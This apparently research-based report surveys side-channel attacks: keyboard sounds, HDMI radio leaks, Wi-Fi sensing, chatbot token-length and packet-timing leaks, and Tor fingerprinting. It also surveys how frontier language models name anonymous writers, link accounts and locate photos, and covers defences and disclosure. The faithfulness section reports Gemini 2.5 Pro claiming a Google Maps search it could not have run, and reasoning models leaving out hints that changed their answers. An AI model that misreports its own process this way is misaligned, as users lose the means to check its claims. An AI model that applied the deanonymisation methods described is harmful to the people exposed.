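Each key on a keyboard makes a slightly different sound, partly because the case vibrates differently depending on where the key sits. In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) placed an iPhone 13 mini 17 cm from a 2021 MacBook Pro and recorded 25 presses of each of 36 keys (the letters and digits). They turned each sound into a picture of its frequencies over time and trained an image-recognition network on most of them. The network identified the right key for 95% of 180 other presses, compared with about 3% for random guessing. In five of its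 nine mistakes, it chose a key one away from the right one.

Accuracy was 93% on typing recorded through the video-calling program Zoom. But Zoom made the recording on the laptop itself, in a meeting with no other participants, so the sound never crossed the internet.

The recordings were also unlike normal typing, because someone pressed the same key 25 times in a row. Harrison and colleagues report that touch typing cut recognition from 64% to 40% in an earlier experiment. Even 95% accuracy per key would recover a full eight-character password only 66% of the time, if errors are independent.

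Older systems relied on sound features that engineers chose by hand, and several teams found that neural networks did worse than simpler classifiers. Newer networks learn useful features from the recordings, but some of these may be specific to the keyboard recorded.

### New keyboards, new typists and noise

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards, sometimes in noisy public places. They trained networks on some keyboards and tested them on others.

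| System | Keys right, keyboards used in training | Keys right, new keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| Image network (CoAtNet-S) | 90.7% | 49.6% |
| Speech network (wav2vec2) | 92.4% | 51.8% |
| Speaker-recognition network (ECAPA-TDNN) | 95.3% | 58.1% |
| Best combination of two networks | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% |

Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, explains that the ordinary networks learn the sound of a particular keyboard rather than the sound of each key. Every recording combines the keystroke with the resonance of the laptop's case. That resonance can help a network identify keys on a laptop it was trained on, but it misleads the network on another laptop. This is shortcut learning, as with the knee X-rays that seemed to reveal who drank beer.

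DECKER filters out much of the resonance. During training, it also penalises the network for retaining information about which keyboard made the sound, and it alters recordings to imitate unrecorded keyboards. A separate classifier could identify the keyboard from the network's internal data 94% of the time without the filter and 22% of the time with it.

The 81% accuracy still overstates what a real eavesdropper could achieve, because the recording software logged exactly when each key was pressed. When Maurya and colleagues shifted those times randomly by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy fell to just under 70%. Harrison and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which accuracy fell from 91% to 72% with new typists, but the keyboards were also new, so the drop can't be attributed to the typists alone.

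Language models can correct many of the errors in text recovered from keyboard sounds. In *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025) added artificial noise to Harrison and colleagues' recordings and used the resulting recognition errors to garble 1,000 English sentences. They scored the text by its overlap with the original, from 0 to 1. For the phone recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the score from 0.08 to 0.92 at medium noise and from 0.02 to 0.64 at high noise. A model about 67 times smaller did nearly as well after training on the task. The original recordings did not include the space bar, so Ayati and colleagues assumed that spaces were as easy to recognise as letters.

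On the new keyboards, DECKER recovered 43% of sentences exactly without GPT-4 and 73% with it. The 43% is oddly high for 81% accuracy per key, since random mistakes would leave almost no long sentence intact. The mistakes must have clustered in some of the sentences.

This kind of repair helps much less with random strings. Maurya tested a related system for recordings of calls. With a language model, it got 8% of characters wrong in ordinary text, but its error rate on random strings fell only from 31% to 28%. A random password is therefore safer than one made of words, even when the microphone records both equally well.

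### Reading a screen from its cable

The cable between a computer and its monitor gives off weak radio waves, and researchers have publicly reconstructed screen images from such waves since the 1980s. HDMI, the usual digital connection, makes this harder than older analogue cables did because it encodes each eight-bit colour value as ten bits, so a small change in brightness can greatly change the signal.

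*Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) captured these waves with an antenna close to the cable. An affordable radio receiver is far too slow to measure every bit, so each measurement combined several tens of bits, making them impossible to recover exactly. The team instead trained a network on pairs of screen images and signals to estimate which image most plausibly produced a given signal.

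The table shows the average share of characters that text-recognition software read differently from the original screen.

| Method | Character error rate on real signals |
|---|---|
| Conventional signal processing | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulated signals | 49.4% |
| Network trained on real signals, using only their strength | 43.6% |
| Network trained on real signals, using strength and phase | 35.3% |
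| Network trained on simulated signals, then real ones | 29.8% |

The conventional program also displayed signal strength, so the drop from 92% to 44% came from interpreting the same kind of measurement better. The network had learned what letters, windows and web pages look like. Including the phase, which describes the waves' timing, added information that the conventional program had discarded.

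The network's training on typical screens also explains some of its failures. It garbled symbols such as τ and π, which were rare in the training pictures. In simulations, fonts missing from the training pictures raised the error rate from about 30% to 49%, and a little extra training on those fonts brought it back to 30%. In one example with a different screen resolution, the network got half the characters wrong. Fernández and colleagues suggest training a separate version for each resolution, which is feasible because HDMI supports a limited number of resolutions.

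### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

People reflect and block radio waves, so Wi-Fi signals carry traces of their bodies and how they walk. To aim its transmissions at a phone or laptop, a modern router sends a known signal, and the device replies with a compressed report of how that signal arrived. As *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) explains, devices send this report unencrypted, so a nearby receiver can collect it without breaking into the router or the device.

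*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) describes earlier experiments that used this feedback to identify users, recognise gestures and locate people. *Path to Diversity* (2026) cites studies on inferring identity, counting crowds and stealing passwords typed into payment terminals.

*WhoFi* (2025) uses deep learning to recognise people from the fuller measurements that Wi-Fi devices make of the signal. It matches a person to an earlier recording, which reveals their name only if that recording is linked to it. The paper uses a public dataset because earlier work on private data was hard to replicate or compare.

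The reports depend on the room as well as the person, so moving to another room, or perhaps just moving the furniture, can change the pattern. If researchers record each volunteer in a single session, a network may learn to recognise the session instead of the volunteer. The most convincing tests would therefore record each volunteer on different days and in different rooms. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) cites studies from as early as 2016 on identifying people by Wi-Fi, and others on recognising them whichever way they walk or in unfamiliar settings.

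### A chatbot's reply from the lengths of its words

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. Chatbots write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and many services used to send each token as soon as the model produced it. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could therefore work out the length of every token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." appears as tokens of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters, counting the space before each word.

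Many different sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ... and a ...", where the first missing noun has four letters and the second has five. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes nearly 800,000 combinations. Identifying the right one takes almost 20 bits of information that the lengths don't provide.

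The team trained a language model to turn lengths back into text, using each reconstructed passage as context for the next. The model was trained on more than half a million GPT-4 replies, and the table shows its results on 10,000 others. A segment is roughly a sentence.

| Result | First segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic counted as right | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Meaning almost the same | 28.9% | 5.5% |
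| Every character right | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's figures of 29% and 55% therefore apply to opening sentences, not whole replies. Its test for whether the topic was right, a similarity score from another model, was also generous. One reconstruction that passed replaced "mental focus" and "productivity" with "weight loss" and "inflammation" in a sentence about the benefits of certain foods, which would mislead an eavesdropper about the user's concern.

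The method relied heavily on the stock phrases that chatbots often use to open their replies. When Weiss and colleagues trained it on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, it got the topic of the first segment right only 5% of the time. With captured ChatGPT traffic, it succeeded for 38% of first segments from the web version but only 18% from the developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

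### Picking out one topic

Detecting a single topic is easier than reconstructing a reply. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 chatbot models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings repeated 100 times each, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. Similar questions tend to get similar replies, so the researchers trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings. For 17 of the models, the best classifier's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was above 97%.

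Analyzing this kind of trace does not always require a deep network. For GPT-4o mini, a conventional decision-tree method did as well as the neural networks.

The paper also projects that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, a classifier could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. The test was too small to support this, as with the forecast for matching Reddit accounts when matches are rare. The published figures imply that each test had about 2,340 unrelated questions, since a single false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% precision reported for several models at 50% recall. Even if a test produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be about 13 in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

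The test was also easy because the unrelated questions were about topics like rainbows and coding courses, so it does not show whether a classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. But accuracy improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than the researchers did.

### Website fingerprinting in the laboratory and on the real network

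Tor is a network that hides which websites people visit by passing their encrypted traffic through three volunteer-run computers, called relays. The first relay, the guard, receives the user's internet address but not the destination. *Website fingerprinting* is an attempt to infer the destination from the pattern of traffic. Tor puts all data into units of equal size, but their number, direction and timing still vary from page to page.

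Many laboratory studies of website fingerprinting report high accuracy, but they use automated browsers that load one page at a time. Real users open several tabs, play videos and visit pages the researchers never recorded. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) credits Cherubin and colleagues with the first large evaluation on real users' traffic. Accuracy was much lower than in the laboratory, and the attack worked only when the observer was looking for a small set of sites.

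Shadbeh and colleagues argue that this result was too pessimistic. The earlier team had collected its training data at the last relay, where only a site's domain is visible, so it had to give every page on a site the same label. Shadbeh's team recorded its own automated visits to the target pages at a guard relay and mixed them with real users' traffic, without collecting those users' addresses or destinations. On networks that had not supplied training data, the best method detected 92% of visits to the target pages, and 96% of the visits it flagged were to those pages. When the same networks supplied both training and test data, these figures rose to 97% and 98%. Methods that ignored timing were less affected by a change of network, because timing depends on the connection as well as the page.

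These results assume that one visit in 11 is to a target page. If the share were one in 1,000 and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 18% of the positive answers would be right. The target visits were also automated. The study therefore shows that the attack still works amid real background traffic, but it does not show that real visits to target pages are as easy to recognise as automated ones.

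A guard has an advantage over an internet provider because it can separate the traffic from different tabs. Tor can now split a page's traffic between two routes, each with its own guard. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a guard that saw only part of the traffic found 52% of target visits. A guard with a faster connection, which attracts more of the traffic, found 88%.

### Why padding can work completely or only partly

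Padding can defeat even a perfect classifier, because processing a trace cannot add information about its source. Suppose a chatbot service sent every reply as the same number of equal-sized packets at the same fixed intervals, filling the unused space with meaningless data. All replies would leave identical traces, so the likelihood ratio between any two topics would be 1 and an observer would have no information about the topic beyond the prior.

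Such a service would waste a lot of bandwidth and make users wait, so companies prefer weaker protection. Random padding obscures the length of each token, but the noise averages out over a long reply. If a service adds 0 to 15 random characters to each token, a single packet's size reveals little about its token's length. Over 400 tokens, however, the average length is uncertain by only about a quarter of a character, so two styles of reply are still easy to tell apart if their average token lengths differ by a whole character.

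McDonald and Bar Or tested three partial defences on GPT-4o mini, where the defences were less effective than usual. The scores use the same precision measure as before.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers think the risk that remains after random padding is probably too small to matter with current methods, though better attacks could change that. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models they tried. Sending the whole reply at once would hide the individual token lengths but not the total length, and users would no longer see the answer appear as the model writes it.

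The internet company Cloudflare added random padding after Weiss and colleagues reported the problem. After McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The *Whisper Leak* results all predate these fixes, so they do not describe how exposed those companies' users are now.

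Harrison and colleagues report that fake keystroke sounds protect typing during calls better than white noise, which software can filter out. They suggest that calling programs could remove keystroke sounds before transmitting the audio. That would leave a listener on the call with no keystrokes to analyse, but a phone on the same desk could still record the typing.

Adding noise to the image on a screen is an unusually effective defence because of how HDMI encodes the signal. Fernández and colleagues changed each pixel's brightness by a few levels out of 256, too little for a viewer to notice, and most of the reconstructed text became illegible. When they put a visible colour gradient behind the text, the neural network used for reconstruction failed completely. They tested both defences on networks trained with ordinary screens, so a network trained with altered screens might recover some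 of the text.

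## Does the ability come from reasoning or from knowledge learned in training?

A model that names the writer of an unsigned review may have inferred the answer from clues in the text, or it may have recognised someone its training data covered heavily. If the ability is mainly reasoning, accuracy should rise when the model reasons for longer, even for people its training data barely covered. If it is mainly knowledge, accuracy should depend on how much the training data included about each person, and longer reasoning should barely help with people it hardly covered.

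Knowledge learned in training explains the results for unsigned texts better than reasoning does. But extra reasoning seems to help a good deal with people the model has learned only a little about, and it also helps when the evidence is in the prompt.

### Accuracy follows exposure

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the best models, so in *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai and colleagues estimated how much of each writer's work the models had seen. For Reddit users, they counted posts and comments in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026, the last year before Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff.

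| User's posts and comments in the forum that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 right | Opus 5.5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction follows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 4% of the stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, half of the stories by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000.

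Heavy users might be easier to recognise for other reasons. They may return to the same few subjects or have a more settled style. They are also better guesses even without reading the comment, because someone who writes a tenth of a forum's long comments has a one in ten chance of having written any given one. But a model can use those odds only if it has learned who is active on the forum.

The team also gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its *familiarity* with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2's accuracy in attributing ICML reviews rose steadily with familiarity, from 0% for reviews by people it rated 0 to 76% for reviews by people it rated 3. The reviews were confidential, so the model must have learned about the reviewers from other writing.

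Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings were better than posting activity at predicting which Reddit accounts it could identify (AUC of 0.89 versus 0.78). Among accounts with similar activity, it named 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others. One model's ratings also predict another's success. Opus 5.5 named 35% of the journal reviewers that Google's Argon rated as familiar, and under 5% of the rest. The ratings therefore seem to measure something about the people, probably how much public writing by or about them exists, rather than a quirk of one model.

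Trying again does not make up for missing knowledge. Over five runs, Fable 5.2 was right every time on 93% of comments by the users it had the most knowledge of, and on 0.4% of comments by users it had no knowledge of.

The task partly guarantees this result, though, because a model without a list of candidates can name only people it has learned about. To find out what reasoning contributes, researchers have to vary the model's reasoning while holding its knowledge constant.

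### What extra reasoning adds

Desai and colleagues did this with 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often the models named the right account at the lowest and highest levels. Each model's own ratings determine its groups, so the columns cover somewhat different accounts.

| Familiarity of the account | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
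|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (0–0.5) | 0% → 8% | 0% → 0.5% | 5% → 8% |
| Slight (0.75–1.5) | 8% → 38% | 11% → 34% | 28% → 40% |
| Moderate (1.75–2.5) | 70% → 85% | 61% → 76% | 57% → 64% |
| High (2.75–3) | 88% → 89% | 76% → 88% | 71% → 82% |

Fable 5.2's results look like those of a person trying to remember a name. It produces the names it knows well immediately, so longer reasoning adds nothing. For strangers, it has little to recall. Longer reasoning helps most with slightly familiar people, whose names it has stored but cannot retrieve immediately. Accuracy for this group barely changed between low effort (8%) and medium (7%), then rose to 18% at high and 38% at maximum.

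The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because Fable 5.2's slightly familiar group contains only 19 accounts. The team also gives a second pair of figures for the group, a rise from 8.4% to 44.2%, which apparently covers only the comments the model answered at both settings.

The other models fit the pattern less well. Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved by 11 to 12 percentage points on the accounts they knew best, and Argon's gain was barely larger on the accounts it knew slightly. Fable 5.2 may show no gain on the accounts it knew best because it already scored 88% on them and had little room to improve.

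The team ran this comparison for the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Fable 5.2 declines to name people far more often than it does through the ordinary developer interface. Some of the gain from effort could therefore come from fewer refusals.

The 8% of comments by supposedly unknown users don't prove that Fable 5.2 deduced who wrote them either, because a model can underrate its own knowledge. In the main Reddit test, Argon named the right user for 126 comments, and 70 of those came from accounts that it had rated below 1.5. The rating question asks what the model knows about a given name. Producing the name from someone's writing is a different task, and a model may manage one and fail at the other.

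### Remembering a fact that does not come at once

Tests with ordinary facts support the idea that reasoning helps a model remember. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model might get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (a lost key).

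To tell these apart, the team tested each fact in two ways:

1. *Is it stored?* The model read the article up to the point where the fact appears, then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first.
2. *Can the model recall it?* The model answered four questions about the fact without the article. Two asked in the same direction as the article, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get each question right in more than half of its attempts.

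GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the best models, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%.

Rare facts benefited most. The table compares facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
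|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Improvement with reasoning | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

This resembles the results for Reddit accounts, including the smaller gain that Opus 5.5 and Argon made on the ones they already knew well.

Reasoning helped the models recall facts they had stored much more often than it helped them work out facts they had never stored. In the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Some of the recovered facts in the second group may have been good guesses, or stored facts that the storage test had missed.

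The direction of the question matters for naming authors, because an unsigned text gives facts about a person without the name, whereas a biography or profile page starts with the name. GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the questions that followed the article's order and 74% of the reversed ones, even though it had stored the facts. Reasoning reduced the gap to two points. Reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. Models can therefore recognise an answer that they can't produce unaided, which may be one reason a list of suspects helps so much in identifying a writer.

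### How writing more words helps a model remember

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge is the same either way. In one test, 90% of the 1,000 questions needed only one fact. Reasoning helped about as much with these as with the more complicated ones, although there were too few of the latter to compare precisely.

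Reasoning may help simply because it lets the model do more computation before answering, since a language model performs a fixed amount for each token it writes. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching on the reasoning mode. On the first set, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens stopped helping and then lowered accuracy. Filler of any length helped less than real reasoning.

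The rest of the benefit came mainly from the content of the model's reasoning, which tended to list related facts and possible answers. The team extracted a short list of those facts, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the list to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement, measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. A model trying to name the writer of a review about income and happiness might likewise begin by listing the researchers, papers and universities it associates with the subject, and one of these might help it recall the right name.

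The method can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact separately, this time with web search, and found that reasoning containing false facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Accuracy improved when they favoured attempts whose facts had all passed the check.

Models may not yet make full use of what they know. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. Developers already train models extensively to reason about mathematics but give them less practice in recalling facts. When Ma and Hewitt rewarded a model for correct answers to trivia questions, its score rose by 9.9% on that kind of question but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA,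 a test of harder-to-retrieve facts. If such training became more effective, models might name more writers without reading anything new about them.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

Recall matters less when a model is given both sets of information it has to compare. In Lermen and colleagues' matching system, the model reads summaries of two profiles and judges whether they describe the same person. It doesn't need to know about either person beforehand, so this is a better test of reasoning about evidence than asking for a name from memory.

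The team compared low and high reasoning effort in two of its tests. The table shows recall at different levels of precision.

| Precision required | LinkedIn to Hacker News, low → high effort | Film fans on Reddit, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.0% → 54.2% | 5.2% → 8.5% |
| 98% | 44.8% → 50.0% | – |
| 99% | 36.0% → 45.1% | 1.4% → 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning effort made no difference to recall at 90% precision but raised it by nine percentage points at 99%. A cheaper model first picked the most likely of 100 candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then checked that pair at low or high effort. Extra reasoning by GPT-5.2 therefore could not bring in candidates that the first model had passed over, but it could give the right matches higher confidence than the wrong ones. This matters much more when only one match in a hundred may be wrong than when one in ten may be.

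High effort helped with the film fans at both levels of precision for which results are available. Their profiles contained only film reviews, so the evidence was weaker, and carefully comparing two opinions about the same scene may have mattered more than it did for people whose profiles listed their employers.

The gain at 99% precision in the LinkedIn test is too large for sampling error alone to explain, although a few wrong matches determine where the 99% cut-off falls. The results therefore support the reasoning explanation for this task. The model still needs background knowledge, such as which jobs use a certain programming language, but it doesn't need to have learned anything about the individual.

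### Locating photos without written reasoning

A model can locate a photo without reasoning in words. PIGEON, which beat one of the best GeoGuessr players, predicts a location directly from the picture. Telling a general-purpose model how to reason has not helped much. The long instructions used with the famous beach photo made o3's guesses slightly worse on average, and a checklist of visual evidence did not help models correct a misleading hint.

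Talreja's team tested models with and without a built-in reasoning phase on 500 Street View scenes. GPT-4.1, which has no such phase, named the right country 78% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5, which has one. The difference may not come from reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways and GPT-4.1 also had to write out its evidence. But GPT-4.1 must recognise most of the countries fairly directly to get 78% right without a reasoning phase.

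That is what one would expect if locating a photo depends mostly on knowing what places look like. Reasoning should help more when clues in a picture point to different places, or when the model has to recall a fact, such as which countries use a particular kind of number plate. A better test would be to run one model on the same photos with reasoning on and off, as Gekhman and colleagues did with factual questions.

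### Conclusions that a model reaches during training

The distinction between knowledge and reasoning is also blurry, because a model can make inferences while it is being trained. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues took language models that had finished their original training and trained them further on statements giving the distance between an unnamed city and various known ones. No single statement revealed which city it was. Afterwards, the models could say that it was Paris and answer questions about it without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

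In other experiments, models that had seen only individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could define it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

Something similar could happen to a person who has posted under a pseudonym for years. One comment might mention a tram, another a hospital job and a third a degree from Leeds. Training might combine these details into a profile of the writer, and a model that later used this profile would seem to recall a fact that no document had stated. The authorship tests cannot show whether this happens, because they only record whether the model gives the right name.

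In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born, with each fact in a separate document. The models could combine the two facts to name the spouse's birthplace when they wrote out the steps, but not without written reasoning. Training can therefore combine many pieces of evidence about one thing, as with the distances to Paris, and still leave two facts unconnected until the model reasons about them.

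### Do the clues a model cites explain its answer?

A model's explanation doesn't reliably describe how it reached an answer, so reading it can't reliably show how much came from reasoning. Talreja's team asked three leading GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, to write down how they would locate the 500 scenes. All three players covered 150 of the scenes and one player covered each of the rest, which produced 800 explanations. A judging model then scored from 0 to 100 how closely each AI model's explanation matched an expert's.

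| Who located the scene | Right country | Match with an expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts | 90–97% | 57 (with one another) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58% | 24 |
| A model told the place but not shown the picture | – | 18 |

The best models named about as many countries correctly as the weakest of the three experts, but none explained its answers as well. Among the large models, those with more accurate answers did not give better explanations. GPT-4.1 scored highest for its explanations and lowest for its answers. The small model Llama wrote explanations hardly closer to an expert's than those of a model that was given the location without the picture and made up plausible evidence for it.

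Experts typically start with a broad region and narrow it down, while the models tended to state a conclusion and then justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a roadside post in the Czech Republic a standard German design and concluded that the scene was in Germany. It correctly placed a village in Ukraine, but claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to Google Maps. The models also overlooked small but informative details, such as distant snow poles in Norway or the yellow and black stripes on a bridge in Panama.

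A true explanation can still get a low score. The experts scored only 57 when compared with one another, because several clues can identify the same country. A model that did rely on the colour of the soil would lose points if the expert had mentioned the road markings instead. The judging model was also imperfect, as its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human graders.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer. Testing this requires changing a clue and checking whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and gave them to two models that are now old. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

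Conversely, a model may cite a clue that it doesn't need. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. In nearly a tenth of its explanations for texts by people, Opus 5.5 argued that the text was too old to be AI-written because it mentioned a date before 2022. The team then changed every year in 190 texts to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on who had written them, about as many as when it judged the same texts twice. The dates had more effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas.

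The written reasoning still helps to some extent. Asking for the evidence as well as a verdict made the models more accurate in this test, and in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the facts that a model wrote down helped it find the answer. But the same experiments showed that writing filler can also help a model, so part of the computation does not appear in the text. A user can check whether a cited clue is real and whether it supports the conclusion, but not whether the model depended on it.

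The factor that a model calls decisive deserves particular caution. When Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed the same texts to an author several times, each model listed nearly the same evidence every time, with an agreement score of about 0.93 out of 1. Each model's choice of deciding factor was less consistent, with scores of 0.73 for Opus 5.5 and 0.79 for Argon.

### A dense prior makes a sparse cue enough

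Bayes' rule shows how knowledge and reasoning combine. If a model has never come across a writer, it gives that writer's name starting odds of practically zero, and no phrase in the text can raise them enough to matter. This is why Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0.

A few clues can be enough to identify a writer the model learned about in training. Suppose a model is given an anonymous review of a paper on economic growth and happiness, and its knowledge of the field narrows the likely reviewers to 50 people. Choosing one of 50 takes less than six bits of information, compared with 33 for choosing one person on Earth. A specialist's view of the subject and a preference for British spelling could supply much of those six bits. The review seems to contain far too little evidence to someone who doesn't know the field, because most of the information needed to identify the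 reviewer was already in the model.

Reasoning helps the model use that information. If the right name is not among the first names the model produces, listing related people and papers may bring it up, and the model can then compare it with the others. If somebody supplies a list of candidates, as in the matching of LinkedIn and Hacker News accounts, the model only has to compare them and does not need to recall the name. It can then identify people it could never have named unaided, provided somebody has collected enough of their writing to compare.

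## Do the models exceed human ability, or only human expectation?

Fable 5.2 can recognise more writers than any editor could, but a reviewer's close colleague might recognise the same review just as quickly. Whether a model exceeds human ability depends on which people it competes with and how much time they have. Accounts of surprising cases often run together three claims:

1. The model does what no person can do.
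2. The model does what only experts can do.
3. The model does cheaply what a patient person could do.

All three look alike to someone who could not have made the inference themselves. The table sorts the cases by the claim the evidence best supports.

| Case | How people do | Best-supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sex from a retinal photo, race from a chest X-ray | Specialists see no clue | No person can do it |
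| Screen text from stray radio waves | Nobody can read the raw signal | No person can do it |
| Location of an outdoor photo | Top GeoGuessr players are in the same range | Only experts can do it |
| Age, home or job from posts | Careful readers supplied the answers that the models had to match | A patient person could do it |
| Linking two accounts | Skilled investigators do it slowly | A patient, skilled person could do it |
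| Naming the writer of one text | Colleagues sometimes manage it | Unsettled |

Ordinary people are easier to beat than experts at locating photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which o3 located 50 personal selfies much more accurately than non-experts did.

### The same clues at a lower price

Lermen and colleagues make the third claim about their own system for linking accounts. They argue that it uses signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is the lower cost. They use the term *practical obscurity* for the protection that the higher cost used to give people with pseudonyms.

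The argument is plausible because a person can follow each step. Anyone can see why two summaries that mention the same employer, town and hobby might match. But the team did not give the same profiles to human investigators, so its statement that the work could take them hours is an estimate. At large scale, it is also hard to tell whether people lack the ability or only the time. Reading 89,000 Hacker News accounts at five minutes each would take one person more than 7,400 hours. An investigator would use a search engine to skip most of them, and might miss the right one.

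Naming the author of a single text is a harder case for this argument. Models cite clues that a person could understand, such as British spelling or a specialist's opinion, but to use them a person would have to know who writes and thinks that way. Probably nobody is familiar with enough writers to match Fable 5.2's results, which span hundreds of machine-learning researchers, the regulars of a C++ forum and many short-story writers.

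People still have the advantage with obscure writers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Opus 5.5 read 91 stories by writers it did not know and named none of the writers. Six people also volunteered their own peer reviews, and it recognised the two most senior in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%. A supervisor might well recognise a PhD student's reviews more often than that.

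The model therefore seems able to recognise more writers than any one person can, though for most texts there is probably someone who would recognise the writer too. Nobody has tested whether an investigator with web access and a few days could match the model.

### How often reviewers recognise authors

The closest evidence on human ability comes from blind peer review, where reviewers sometimes guess who wrote a paper. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues collected such guesses at three computer science conferences in 2016. The review form asked reviewers to name an author if they thought they could identify one, and a guess counted as correct if it matched any of the paper's authors.

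| Conference | Reviews | Reviews with a guess | Reviews with a right guess | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 1,029 | 14% | 10% | 72% |
| OOPSLA | 636 | 30% | 26% | 85% |
| PLDI | 1,154 | 26% | 19% | 74% |

Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic tried to guess who wrote it more often than other reviewers did, but they were not clearly more accurate. At the committee meetings, the organisers repeatedly heard members say they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper and had been wrong.

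Some right guesses came from earlier contact with the work and were not inferred from the text. At ASE, reviewers most often cited the paper's topic (75 times), but 21 times they had already read or reviewed a draft, and three times they had seen a talk about the work.

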